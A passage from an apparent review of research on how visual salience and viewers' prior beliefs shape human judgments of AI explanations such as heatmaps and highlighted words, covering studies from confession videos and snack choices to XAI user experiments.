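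The bias is hard to remove. *Further Evidence of a Robust Point-of-View Bias in Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter, Beers and colleagues, 2002) reports four experiments in which it persisted despite group deliberation, a warning about the bias, instructions to concentrate on the content, and a longer tape. *Evidence of the Camera Perspective Bias in Authentic Videotaped Interrogations* (Lassiter, Ware and colleagues, 2009) found it with real interrogations too. But it has limits. In *Knowing when the camera lies*, Elek, Ware and Ratcliff (2012) reduced it with a judge's instructions, although such instructions had failed in an earlier trial simulation. *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* (1983) reports two experiments with 146 students who watched a discussion. Students with a personal stake in the issue attended to the arguments regardless of which speaker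 was more prominent, while the others were swayed by prominence.

Most of the confession studies come from Lassiter and his co-authors, so evidence from other laboratories is especially useful.

### Does the camera change salience or information?

Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019) ran eight experiments for *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage*. A police body camera shows little of the officer who wears it, while a dashboard camera usually shows the whole officer. People who watched body camera footage judged the wearer's actions less intentional than people who watched dashboard footage did, with an average correlation of 0.30 between camera type and judged intent.

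One experiment tested whether people judge actions less intentional in body camera footage than in dashboard footage because they see less of the wearer. In it, 308 people watched short clips of actions such as tipping over a cup or kicking over a bin. They rated intent at 4.97 out of 7 on average when the body camera showed none of the wearer's body, and 6.46 when it showed the wearer's arms or feet, about the same as the 6.40 for the dashboard view. Across all 26 clips in the eight experiments, people judged actions more intentional when the actor was on screen for a larger share of the clip.

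Turner and colleagues attribute this to visual salience, but a viewer who cannot see the arm also lacks evidence about how the cup fell. One of their failed predictions also suggests that this missing evidence may matter. They expected that adding the wearer's name and photograph to the clip would draw attention to the wearer and change judgments of intent, but the ratings barely differed (5.48 with them and 5.42 without). They speculate that moving limbs matter more because they give cues to what the actor is thinking.

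The confession studies have the same problem. A suspect-focused tape shows the suspect's expressions and hides the detective's, so viewers may report less pressure from the detective because they saw less of it. The two versions of each tape also differ in much more than local feature contrast, which is what vision scientists mean by salience. A set of five experiments came closer to isolating contrast by making one person in a scene stand out through brightness, movement, a complex pattern or novelty. The results were messier. Explanations of a person's behaviour depended less consistently on how conspicuous that person was than on how conspicuous the other people present were.

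### Changing only the order of the words

Text allows a cleaner test, because the same facts can appear in a different order. *Salience and the Cognitive Mediation of Attribution* (Smith and Miller, 1979) used sentences such as "The vegetables at the Italian restaurant are liked by Tony", which put either the person or the object first. Pryor and Kriss had already shown that people identify the first-mentioned item faster, which is independent evidence that word order changes how readily an item comes to mind. Ease of coming to mind is a looser notion of salience than colour contrast.

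In the first study, 84 students read 16 such sentences and rated how far the person and the object had each caused the situation. Every sentence came with background facts that pointed to either the person or the object. For example, if almost nobody else likes the vegetables and Tony likes most vegetables, Tony is probably the cause. Smith and Miller subtracted the rating for the object from the rating for the person. Putting the person first raised this score from 1.32 to 2.03, a change of 0.71. Background facts that pointed to the person instead of the object raised it from −1.74 to 5.08, a change of 6.82, which is nearly ten times the effect of word order.

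Thinking harder did not remove the effect of word order. Some students had to write down several possible explanations before they answered, and considered 3.1 on average. Word order influenced them about as much as it influenced students who only ticked two scales. The effect of the background facts, however, shrank from 8.3 points to 4.6. In a second study, with 107 volunteers, the effect of word order was larger after a 30-minute delay. Smith and Miller suggest that people form some causal impressions while they read a sentence, and rely on those impressions once they have forgotten the supporting facts.

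This suggests that the red toy would seem slightly more influential if a written explanation mentioned it first. A reviewer who has seen how the classifier treats photographs without toys should mostly rely on that evidence. But many reviewers have no such evidence, so small influences like word order could affect their judgments more.

### Why looking time does not explain the effect

In *Causal Attribution to Salient Stimuli* (1981), McArthur and Ginsberg recorded where people looked to test whether longer looking explains illusory causation, the tendency to judge whatever stands out as more influential. People did look longer at salient stimuli, but looking time did not mediate their causal judgements. If it had, people who looked longer would have given more causal credit, and the effect of salience would have shrunk once the researchers controlled for looking time.

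Salience may therefore affect gaze and judgement separately. A failed mediation test is not conclusive, because a noisy measure can hide a real link, and looking time is a poor measure of what a person took in. Still, the result is another reason to ask reviewers what they believe rather than infer it from eye-tracking.

Another possible explanation is that people give salient things more credit because they remember more visual detail about them. *Structural models for the mediation of salience effects on attribution* (Fiske, Kenny and Taylor, 1982) tested this. A conventional analysis supported it, but a statistical model of the whole chain, from salience through memory to credit, made it implausible. A better explanation was memory for information that people regard as a sign of causal influence, such as, presumably, one speaker changing the subject.

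Lassiter, Geers and colleagues (2002) argue from four studies in *Illusory Causation* that people's point of view changes how they first divide up and register what they see, before they reflect on it or try to remember it. *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006) reports three experiments that interfered with this stage. Participants saw a photograph of the apparent victim and then watched a confession. Some had to picture the victim throughout, which uses some of the same mental resources as seeing, while others rehearsed an eight-digit number. Only picturing the victim disrupted the camera bias. This fits a perceptual explanation, but picturing the victim throughout may also change how a person judges the suspect, in a way that rehearsing digits would not.

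If conspicuousness affects reviewers' judgments this early, asking them to reflect on an explanation afterwards may not undo the effect. That would explain why extra thought didn't help in Smith and Miller's study, and why most of the remedies tried with confessions achieved little.

### Choices between snacks and laptops

Experiments on consumer choice control salience more tightly. In *Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice*, Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues (2011) had seven hungry people rank 15 snacks and then make 1,050 choices between pairs of them. The researchers kept one snack in each pair at full brightness, dimmed the rest of the screen to 65%, and showed the display for 70 to 500 milliseconds. Participants later ate one of the snacks they had chosen.

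Below 200 milliseconds, brightness influenced choices more than preference did. Above that, preference had more influence, but brightness still had a detectable effect at 500 milliseconds. The effect was larger when participants had only a weak preference. Participants chose the brighter but less preferred snack at least 40% of the time when it ranked fewer than seven places below the other.

Distraction made the effect of brightness last longer. When five people made similar choices while keeping a running count of colour changes, preference clearly outweighed brightness only when the display lasted 1.5 seconds. Even so, at the longest exposures brightness influenced choices less than a difference of one place in a participant's ranking.

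Part of the effect at short exposures may be sensible. Someone who sees two snacks for 70 milliseconds may identify only the bright one, and it is reasonable to choose a snack they recognise over one they don't. Koch, Rangel and Perona (2010) studied quick choices for money in *Optimal reward harvesting in complex perceptual environments*. In a summary for Caltech, Ticehurst reports that participants combined value and salience as an ideal Bayesian observer would, making the best possible use of uncertain information.

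Salience seems to affect these choices through gaze, unlike in causal judgements. Towal, Mormann and Koch (2013) modelled eye movements and choices together in *Simultaneous modeling of visual saliency and value computation improves predictions of economic choice* and concluded that salience influences choices less than value does, and only indirectly, by changing where people look.

The effect also varies widely between people. In *The Role of Salience in Multialternative Multiattribute Choice*, Hasan and Trueblood (2024) asked 96 people to make hypothetical choices among three laptops, one of which was often shown in a contrasting colour. A model fitted to each person's choices found that colour gave the salient laptop a head start for 25 people, held it back for 4 and made no clear difference for 67. In some trials one laptop was better on both speed and memory, but people who showed the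 head start did not reliably choose it, perhaps because they had not looked at all the information.

### From people and snacks to explanations

The confession studies resemble the reviewer's task most closely, because the viewer has to infer a hidden cause from what is visible. But both men on the tape are plausible causes of the confession, while a red toy is a poor reason to call an animal a husky. Smith and Miller describe the salience theory as a preference for the most salient *plausible* cause. If so, conspicuousness would matter mainly when reviewers compare plausible heatmaps, such as one highlighting the dog's face and one highlighting its orange collar. The snack experiments also suggest this, since brightness mattered most when preferences were weak.

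The viewers also had to find a cause for themselves, whereas an explanation supplies one. A conspicuous region might shape the reviewer's own guess about what drove the output, and the reviewer might then approve of a heatmap because it agrees with that guess. Salience would then affect approval by changing what the reviewer believes, so an experiment that held belief constant would remove part of the effect being studied.

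The snack and laptop results apply more to display salience than to content salience, because the brightness or colour belonged to the options themselves. A comparable case is a reviewer who picks the more vivid of two heatmaps. But reviewers often judge one explanation at a time, and for much longer than 1.5 seconds. They are also supposed to judge whether the explanation is accurate, whereas choosing a snack is a matter of preference.

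In many of these experiments, conspicuousness changed judgements that had no known correct answer. For example, there is no agreed figure for how much each speaker influenced Taylor and Fiske's conversation. Reviewers often have no known answer to check against either. But some of the tasks did have a right answer. One laptop was sometimes clearly better, and the people in Turner and colleagues' short clips plainly meant to tip over the cup or kick over the bin, yet viewers judged these acts less intentional when they could not see the actor's body. The experiments don't show how far conspicuousness would sway a reviewer who had good evidence about the classifier.

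A reviewer may come to think that the toy mattered and still not approve of the explanation. In Turner and colleagues' last experiment, 203 people eligible for jury service read a police report, and some also watched a video of the incident. Those who watched body-camera footage saw more intent in the officer's actions than those who only read the report (3.09 against 2.10), yet fewer would have indicted him for assault (49% against 73%). The researchers had expected judgements of intent and support for indictment to rise or fall together.

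The reviewer's goal may also matter. Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) argue in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* that attention strengthens evidence relevant to a person's goal, rather than simply making things more attractive. If that holds for explanations, a bright patch should make reviewers rate a heatmap more favorably mainly when they are looking for reasons to accept the output.

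## Experiments on how people read highlighted words and heatmaps

A reviewer who misreads an explanation can draw the wrong conclusion about the model. To find out how often this happens and why, researchers have shown people coloured words or heatmaps and asked how important a marked word was, or how well the marks fit an object. Unlike the studies of confessions and snacks, these experiments used model explanations or displays that looked like them.

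### Words coloured at random

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews. A model had supposedly judged whether each sentence was positive or negative, and the shade of red behind each word supposedly indicated how much the word had influenced that judgment. For each sentence, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one word was to the model. The researchers dropped 58 of the 7,500 ratings because the word was extremely long or the answer took a minute or more.

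In fact the researchers used no model. They chose the shades at random, separately for each worker, so a word that was deep red for one person might be almost white for another. This makes the results more informative, because a real classifier might rely on long words. Those words would then tend to be redder, and workers would be right to rate them higher. With random shades, length has no connection to colour, so if workers still rate long words higher, the cause must lie in how they read the display.

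Random shades often make no sense, for instance when "the" is deep red and "terrible" is nearly white. Workers who noticed this may have trusted the colours less and relied more on their own ideas about which words matter.

To separate the influences on the ratings, Schuff and colleagues used an ordinal generalized additive mixed model. It assumes that each worker forms an impression of a word's importance, $z$, on a continuous scale, and that thresholds along the scale turn this impression into one of the seven ratings. The impression is a sum of separate effects:

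$$z = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + u_{\text{worker}}$$

Each $f$ is a curve fitted to the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. The last term allows for workers who give everything a high rating. The full version also has terms for pairs of factors and for how strongly each worker responds to colour. If the curve for word length is flat, length makes no difference to the ratings of words that are alike in colour and everything else.

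Colour had by far the strongest effect. Its test statistic was 729, while no other single factor had one above 5, and its curve covered a much wider range of ratings than any other. Ratings rose steadily with the depth of the red, except among the very deepest shades, so workers mostly read the colours as intended.

Five other factors had significant effects. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. They were lower in longer sentences. A word of a given shade was rated higher when it was redder than the rest of its sentence. Strongly positive or negative words received higher ratings than neutral ones. Ratings rose gradually over the session, perhaps because workers were cautious at first. A word's position, frequency in the language, capitalization and grammatical role had no significant effect.

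Comments from some workers help explain these results. Several wrote that they had compared the words in a sentence with each other. Others gave their own opinion of how important a word was, although the question was about the model. Some treated a very pale word as if it had no colour.

### Fact-checking in German, and scores from a real model

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings of randomly coloured words in German sentences. The supposed model was a fact-checker. Colour, word length, sentence length and order in the session again affected the ratings. The effect of word length levelled off at about 15 characters instead of reversing at eight, which may be because German words are longer.

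In this experiment, words entirely in capitals scored 1.91 higher on the impression scale than lower-case words, and words with an initial capital scored 0.41 higher. The thresholds between ratings were about 1.7 apart on average, so these differences are roughly one rating point and a quarter of a point. The larger estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.96. The smaller one is hard to interpret because German capitalises every noun, so people may have rated these words higher because they think nouns matter more to a fact-checker.

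Position and grammatical role also had effects in German. Numbers and expressions of time, such as "today", received especially high ratings.

A third experiment replaced the random shades with real scores for a sentiment classifier. The scores came from integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes the input from a blank baseline to the actual text and adds up each word's influence. Sixty new participants each saw 50 sentences in the ordinary colour display and 100 in two alternative displays. In the ordinary display, word length still affected ratings, as did word frequency and whether the word was redder than its neighbours. Sentence length, order and emotional charge had no significant effects. But only a third of the 9,000 ratings came from this display, so small effects would have been harder to detect than in the first experiment.

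### Neighbouring words

People read "New York" as a unit, but most heatmaps colour "New" and "York" separately. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colour of one word changes how people read the next. They used the same question as before, with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checker. In one experiment, 64 people saw random shades, and in the other, 36 saw real scores from SHAP, a method that estimates what each word adds, on average, to different combinations of the other words.

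Two adjacent words counted as a phrase if they belonged together grammatically and also occurred together unusually often, like "ice hockey". With random shades, the effect of a neighbour depended on whether it was part of the same phrase:

- **Assimilation** pulled a word's rating towards its neighbour's colour. If "New" was redder than "York", people rated "York" as more important than its own shade warranted. This happened when the neighbour was the first word of the phrase and the rated word had a medium shade.
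- **Contrast** pushed a word's rating away from its neighbour's colour. In "York since 2013", a deep red "since" made "York" seem less important. This happened with unrelated neighbours on either side.

Neighbouring words also affected ratings when the colours showed SHAP scores, but in a different pattern. The only significant effect was that of a phrase's second word on its first. The second word pulled ratings of pale first words towards its own colour and pushed ratings of medium-coloured ones away from it. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the pattern differs because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random shades do not. Neighbours therefore seem able to distort how people read a word's colour, but the direction is hard to predict.

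The table shows which factors had significant effects in the five experiments when participants saw ordinary colours. The first three columns are from Schuff and colleagues and the last two from Jacovi and colleagues.

| Factor | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, real scores | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
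| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order in the session | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Colour rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Capitals | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Word position | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Emotional charge | yes | not reported | no | not reported | not reported |

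Apart from colour, only word length mattered every time. The table contains 42 tests of factors other than colour, so about two would be significant by chance if none of those factors had an effect. The effect of capitals with random shades on Wikipedia (p = 0.042) could be one of these chance results. Jacovi and colleagues write that they also reproduced the capitals effect with SHAP scores, but their statistics give a p-value of 0.71.

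All five experiments come from largely the same team and ask the same question, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

### Bar charts and colour correction

The two alternative displays in the integrated-gradients experiment were designed to prevent misreadings. In the ordinary display, a coloured box fills the space behind each word, so a ten-letter word gets twice as much red as a five-letter word with the same score. The first alternative replaced the boxes with a bar chart. Each word had a bar in an area of the same size, separate from the text, with a fixed scale from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

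Bar charts removed the effect of word length, whose curve became almost perfectly flat, while the effect of the score itself was about as strong as with colours. Schuff and colleagues had also expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to stop people from judging words relative to each other, but a word's rank within its sentence still affected its rating. Word frequency also still affected ratings. With bars, word position and order in the session had small but significant effects, neither of which was significant with ordinary colours.

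The second alternative kept the coloured boxes but changed their shades to cancel out the expected misreading. It used the statistical model from the first experiment to predict how important each word would seem:

$$b = u(s', x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $u$ is the predicted impression of importance, $s$ is the word's original score, $s'$ is its displayed shade and $x$ is the word's other properties, such as its length. $x_{\text{ref}}$ describes a reference word chosen to be neutral. If $b$ is positive, people will probably overrate the word, so the procedure makes it paler, and if $b$ is negative, the procedure makes it redder. Recolouring one word alters the colour rank of the others, so the procedure goes through the sentence repeatedly, making smaller changes each time. In one example, it made "thanks" paler and an ellipsis redder.

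Correcting the colours worked much less well than using bar charts. The corrected display showed no effect of order in the session, which Schuff and colleagues count as a success, but the ordinary display showed no significant effect in this experiment either, so there was little to correct. Word length still had an effect, though the shape of the curve changed. Sentence length, emotional charge and capitals had significant effects with the corrected colours but not with the ordinary ones.

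A more basic problem with colour correction is that the corrected shade no longer matches the score the attribution method computed, so anyone who reads the colours literally will get the wrong value. The correction also reflects the average worker, although workers differed greatly in how they responded to colour.

### Heatmaps over photographs

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) studied how the format of a heatmap affects whether people think it matches an object. They divided 90 people equally into three groups, which saw either full heatmaps with continuous colours, contour lines, or binary masks that mark each pixel as important or unimportant. In each of 60 trials, participants saw an outlined object and nine versions of the same map with different display settings, such as the cut-off for what to mark. They selected every version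 they thought captured the object well.

Format made no significant difference on its own, but it changed how much people's approval depended on the overlap between map and object. When overlap rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, people approved of about 0.8 more heatmaps out of nine, 0.9 more contour maps and 0.4 more masks. With heatmaps and contour maps, people can see that a region outside the object is only weakly marked and discount it, but a mask doesn't show how strongly each region is marked.

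People were more tolerant of maps that overshot the object than of maps that fell short. An overshooting map covered at least three quarters of the object, but at least three quarters of the map lay outside it. A map that fell short lay mostly inside the object but covered at most a quarter of it. On average, people approved of 3.59 versions of an overshooting map and 2.41 versions of one that fell short.

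The instructions, rather than a liking for large bright areas, may explain this result. They told participants to consider whether the map covered the object, stayed within it, and covered its most characteristic parts. A map that overshoots the object does well on the first and third criteria, while one that falls short is certain to do well only on the second. Whatever the reason, tolerance of overshooting could mislead reviewers. If a heatmap covers both the husky and the snow, a reviewer may accept it as a map of the dog and miss that the classifier relied on the snow.

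Zhao and colleagues also found that people approved of nearly binary maps, whose values cluster at a few levels, more often than of maps with a wide spread of values. This was clearest for maps that overshot the object. The finding is about the values in the map, not a preference for the binary-mask format, which did worse than the other two formats on overshooting maps. Part of the effect probably comes from how the experiment counted approvals. A nearly binary map looks much the same at all nine settings, so someone who likes one version will tend to like the others. A map with more varied values changes a lot between settings, and fewer versions will fit the object.

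There is less evidence that the format changes how well people perform. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of image heatmaps and found only two that varied the visual format of the same kind of map. In one, radiologists diagnosed fractures more accurately with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones, and with ordinary heatmap colours than with red and blue for "fracture" and "no fracture". But the finer detail helped only the more experienced radiologists, and the ordinary colours helped only the less experienced ones. In the other study, it made no difference whether the map used colours or blurred the unimportant regions.

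Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, tested three colour scales on 455 people, who had to decide from a heatmap whether a classifier's prediction was correct. They were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet their average confidence was 73%. The researchers report that the colour scale affected confidence and effort but not accuracy. However, their published tests compare people with and without visual impairments on each scale, rather than one scale with another, so these tests provide little evidence about whether a more vivid scale makes people more confident.

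### Which effects come from salience

The effect of word length is the best evidence for display salience. It disappeared in the bar charts, which used the same words, so the most likely cause is the larger area of red on longer words. The bar charts make it less likely that length mattered because long words take up more of the page even without colour, or because people believe they carry more meaning than words like "of". However, area cannot explain why ratings fell again beyond eight characters in the first English experiment. Nobody recorded eye movements, so people may have read a larger area as a larger amount without the extra red attracting more of their attention.

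Contrast between unrelated neighbours also fits display salience, since salience is relative to the surroundings. Assimilation is different because it depends on knowing that two words form a phrase, which a salience model working from pixels could not detect. Colour rank and sentence length may have more to do with how people use a scale. Someone who does not know how deep the red can get mostly has to compare words with each other. But rank still mattered with bar charts, which had a fixed maximum, so not knowing the maximum can't be the whole explanation.

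The evidence for content salience is much weaker. Capitals, rarity and position might make a word stand out whatever colour is behind it, but each mattered in only one or two of the five experiments. Schuff and colleagues thought centre bias might favour words in the middle of a sentence, but position mattered only in German. These were not strong tests, because ordinary sentences contain few words entirely in capitals and nobody measured surprisal. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how conspicuous the marked regions were in the bare photographs, so their experiment provides no evidence on content salience.

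The other effects seem to come more from readers' beliefs. Strongly emotional words are both vivid and relevant in a review, but the workers' comments suggest that some of them gave their own view instead of the model's. The fact-checking experiment is easier to interpret because German speakers gave higher ratings to numbers and dates, which are not especially vivid but matter a great deal when someone checks a fact. Müller describes a similar misreading of image heatmaps, in which people assume that a region the model used must be relevant if the prediction was correct and irrelevant if it was wrong.

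### Misreading an explanation and preferring it

People can misread a faithful explanation. Suppose that "bad" and "disappointing" influenced a classifier equally, and a heatmap gives them the same shade of red. A reader may still conclude that "disappointing" mattered more, because the longer word has more red behind it. A reader may also interpret an unfaithful heatmap exactly as its designers intended.

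The word experiments therefore support only part of the salience hypothesis. They suggest that larger marks make a word seem at least slightly more important to the model, but they don't show which explanation people would prefer, because participants didn't compare or rate explanations. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study did approve or reject displays, but they judged how well the marks fit an object and knew nothing about what had determined the classifier's output.

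In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each classified 200 research articles with the help of a model. The interface marked important words in the abstract with background colour, darker text or bars beneath the words. The experts found none of the marks very helpful and liked the bars least. For systematic reviews, background colour scored 2.58 out of 5 for helpfulness and bars scored 1.75.

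Bar charts may therefore reduce misreading and still be unpopular with reviewers. The experts may have preferred colour because it was more conspicuous, but they also reported less mental effort with background colour than with bars, so they may have preferred it because it was easier to process. Carvallo and colleagues did not test whether the experts read the colours more accurately.

Readers do not always prefer more conspicuous marks either. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a system that detects fake reviews, most participants disliked word highlighting. They suggested marking fewer words, reducing visual noise and adding notes on why the marked words mattered. The few who saw some value in highlighting liked it as a quick guide when they did not need much depth.

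## Ratings of explanations and the rival account from prior belief

When rating coloured words, some people judged how important they themselves thought a word was, instead of how important it was to the model. Such raters may approve of an explanation because it matches the one they would have given. This is the main rival to the salience hypothesis. The two hypotheses make different predictions about the red toy, whose colour should increase approval of a heatmap for "husky" only if salience drives approval.

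### A theory of how people read heatmaps

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned belief projection into a formula. They propose that people start by assuming the AI will classify an image as they would. People then compare the AI's heatmap with the one they would have drawn for each possible label, and shift their belief towards the label with the better match:

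$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $e$ the heatmap and $c$ a label. The prior, $P(c \mid x)$, is how likely the person thinks it is, before seeing a heatmap, that the AI chose $c$. The likelihood, $p(e \mid c, x)$, is how likely the person would be to give this heatmap as their own explanation of $c$. The sum covers every label under consideration.

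The likelihood depends on the cosine similarity, $s$, between the AI's heatmap and the person's own map, $e^P$:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e^P_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_i)^2}} \qquad\qquad p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda\, e^{-\lambda(1-s)}$$

The sums run over the pixels. The similarity is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they share no marked pixels. The likelihood decays exponentially as similarity falls, at a rate set by $\lambda$, the only parameter that Yang and colleagues fitted to their data. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who showed that people's tendency to treat two things alike falls roughly exponentially as they become less similar.

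Here is one update with invented numbers. A reviewer looks at the photograph of the husky and has to guess whether the classifier's output was "husky" or "dog toy". Before seeing a heatmap, they give "husky" a probability of 0.8. The heatmap marks the 12 squares that show the toy. To explain "husky", the reviewer would have marked 12 squares on the dog's head, so the similarity is 0. To explain "dog toy", they would have marked 12 squares, of which 9 are also in the heatmap, so the similarity is $9/\sqrt{12 \times 12} = 0.75$. With $\lambda = 4$, the likelihood is $4e^{-4} = 0.073$ for "husky" and $4e^{-1} = 1.47$ for "dog toy", and therefore

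$$P(\text{husky}) = \frac{0.073 \times 0.8}{0.073 \times 0.8 + 1.47 \times 0.2} = 0.17$$

The reviewer now thinks the output was probably "dog toy". A heatmap on the dog's face would have raised the probability of "husky" to 0.99. A heatmap on the snow would have left it at 0.8, because it resembles neither of the reviewer's own maps. So if the classifier relied on the snow, the faithful heatmap would give this reviewer no information about the output.

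The theory predicts what people will think the AI's output was, not whether they will approve of the explanation. Reviewers usually know the output already. The theory could naturally be extended to predict that they approve more when the likelihood for that output is high, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

The formula has no term for conspicuousness. Painting the toy grey changes the prediction only if it changes which squares the reviewer would have marked. But if people tend to mark conspicuous regions when they draw their own explanations, a theory based on their drawings would predict well under either hypothesis.

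### How well the theory predicts people's guesses

Yang and colleagues used 89 images, 59 of which a standard classifier had mislabeled. For each image, participants guessed which of two labels the AI had chosen, the true one or an alternative. 41 people saw only the images, and their answers served as the prior. Another 46 people also saw heatmaps. Two more groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew the regions that mattered for each label, and the average drawing served as the person's own map.

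People without heatmaps expected the AI to be right 73% of the time, although it was right on only a third of the images. When the AI was wrong, they correctly guessed its label about 33% of the time, and heatmaps raised this to 47%. When the AI was right, heatmaps lowered the rate of correct guesses slightly, from 86% to 83%. The theory predicted both changes without information about which labels were wrong.

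Across the 89 images, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often people guessed the AI's label. Yang and colleagues did not preregister this analysis, and the correlation is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears. Because people expect the AI to be right, they guess well on images it got right and badly on images it got wrong. Any model that includes this prior expectation will reproduce much of that pattern.

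The preregistered comparisons are a better test. Each one replaces or removes part of the theory and measures how much worse the predictions become for images not used in the fitting.

| Altered version | What it does | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | Ignores the heatmap | 0.014 |
| Pixel distance | Adds up pixel-by-pixel differences instead of using cosine similarity | 0.005 |
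| Symmetric curve | Gives very similar and very dissimilar maps the same likelihood | 0.015 |

All three increases were significant, so the match between a heatmap and people's own drawings helps to predict their guesses. However, people who drew for the true label were told only to enclose the named object, while people who drew for the alternative were told to enclose the regions they believed the AI had attended to. Half of the drawings are therefore outlines of objects rather than explanations. The theory may work partly because people treat a heatmap as a pointer to the object it covers, which is simpler than comparing it with an explanation of their own.

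### Models that do not behave as people expect

Another way to study belief is to change the model so that people's expectations about it are wrong. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) does this with models that answer questions about a passage of text. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is instead of by its logic. For example, people reject the valid argument "all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" more often than the same argument about cats.

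In the first experiment, 123 people predicted the answers of two models. One was an ordinary model, and the other followed an odd rule of answering with the first place in the passage where the question's last word occurred. Some participants saw the ten most influential words highlighted, as ranked by either plain gradients, which are similar to Simonyan and colleagues' method, or integrated gradients. The table shows how often people predicted the model's answer.

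| Highlights | Ordinary model | Odd-rule model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |

Without highlights, people predicting the odd-rule model's answers chose the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, three times as often as they chose the model's answer, even though they saw the model's real answer after every question. Highlights helped a great deal, but the better highlighting method depended on the model. A researcher who tested only the ordinary model would have chosen integrated gradients, which was the worse method for helping people predict the odd-rule model.

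Prior belief also interfered with people's predictions when the ordinary model made mistakes. González and colleagues altered some passages by adding sentences designed to fool models but not people. People who saw plain gradients then predicted the correct answer 60% of the time and the model's actual answer only 49% of the time.

In the second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the model that would perform better. They correctly chose the ordinary model over the odd-rule one 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% of the time with integrated gradients. When the weaker model was a smaller ordinary one, accuracy was 85% with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, which is close to guessing. In that condition, participants complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant in about half of their comments on integrated gradients,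 compared with about 15% for plain gradients.

González and colleagues note that the seemingly irrelevant words may still have influenced the model. They did not measure faithfulness or how conspicuous the highlighted words were. Their results show that people rely on their prior beliefs when they lack better evidence, and that they dismiss highlights they can't make sense of. Conspicuousness could still have influenced which of the sensible-looking highlights people preferred.

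### What goes with a high rating

If people judge heatmaps against their own explanations, ratings should rise with how much the heatmap overlaps with what they would mark. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked 200 crowdworkers to rate from 1 to 10 "how good" the AI was at explaining the cat or dog in a photograph. Ten other people had marked each photograph, and their combined marks gave the most weight to the parts most of them chose, such as faces. Ratings correlated at 0.43 with how well the heatmap matched these marks, and at 0.27 with how well it matched the plain outline of the animal.

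People therefore seem to care which part of the animal a heatmap covers, as the belief account predicts. But the match with the human marks explains only about 18% of the variation in ratings. The marks may also reflect salience, because the instructions asked people to lasso the "salient area(s)" that explained the object. A cat's face identifies the cat and also draws the eye. Mohseni and colleagues then removed any marks outside the animal, so a heatmap could not score higher by showing that the classifier relied on the background. They assumed, without testing, that the heatmaps were faithful.

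They also found signs that appearance matters. Raters gave lower scores to LIME's blocky patches than to the smooth heatmaps of Grad-CAM, a method that locates influential regions using the last layers of the network. How closely the explanations matched human marks did not account for the difference. Raters also penalized heatmaps more for missing part of the animal than for spilling onto the background, much as people did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The wording of the question may have encouraged this, since asking how well the AI explains "the dog" prompts people to check whether the heatmap covers the dog.

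For the far larger PASTA dataset, described in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2026), Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues collected 633,000 ratings of 21,100 explanations, produced by 20 methods for 1,000 images. The raters were 24 people in India trained in explainable AI. One question was whether the explanation was consistent with how the rater would explain the label, and another was whether it could be trusted. The average scores were 2.83 and 2.82 out of 5, and the answers to the two questions were highly correlated.

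The belief account predicts this, but the result may partly reflect a general impression of each explanation. Ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand, and of how widely people would understand it, were also highly correlated with the other two ratings, though their averages were higher, at 3.46 and 3.44.

An appendix to *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* compares the ratings with measurable properties of the heatmaps. Faithfulness, measured with a version of the deletion test, correlated only weakly with the trust rating. The correlation was 0.11 when the researchers covered pixels with black patches and about 0.03 with three other kinds of alteration. Even the higher figure accounts for only about 1% of the variation. Noise in the faithfulness scores may hide a stronger relationship. The raters also had little evidence about what the classifiers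 relied on.

Some other properties had stronger, though still weak, correlations with the ratings:

- **Stability.** Some heatmaps changed a lot when the researchers added noise to the image. Raters trusted these less, with a correlation of −0.26, although they had seen only the original heatmap when they answered that question. Unstable methods may produce messier heatmaps, in which case fluency could explain the result.
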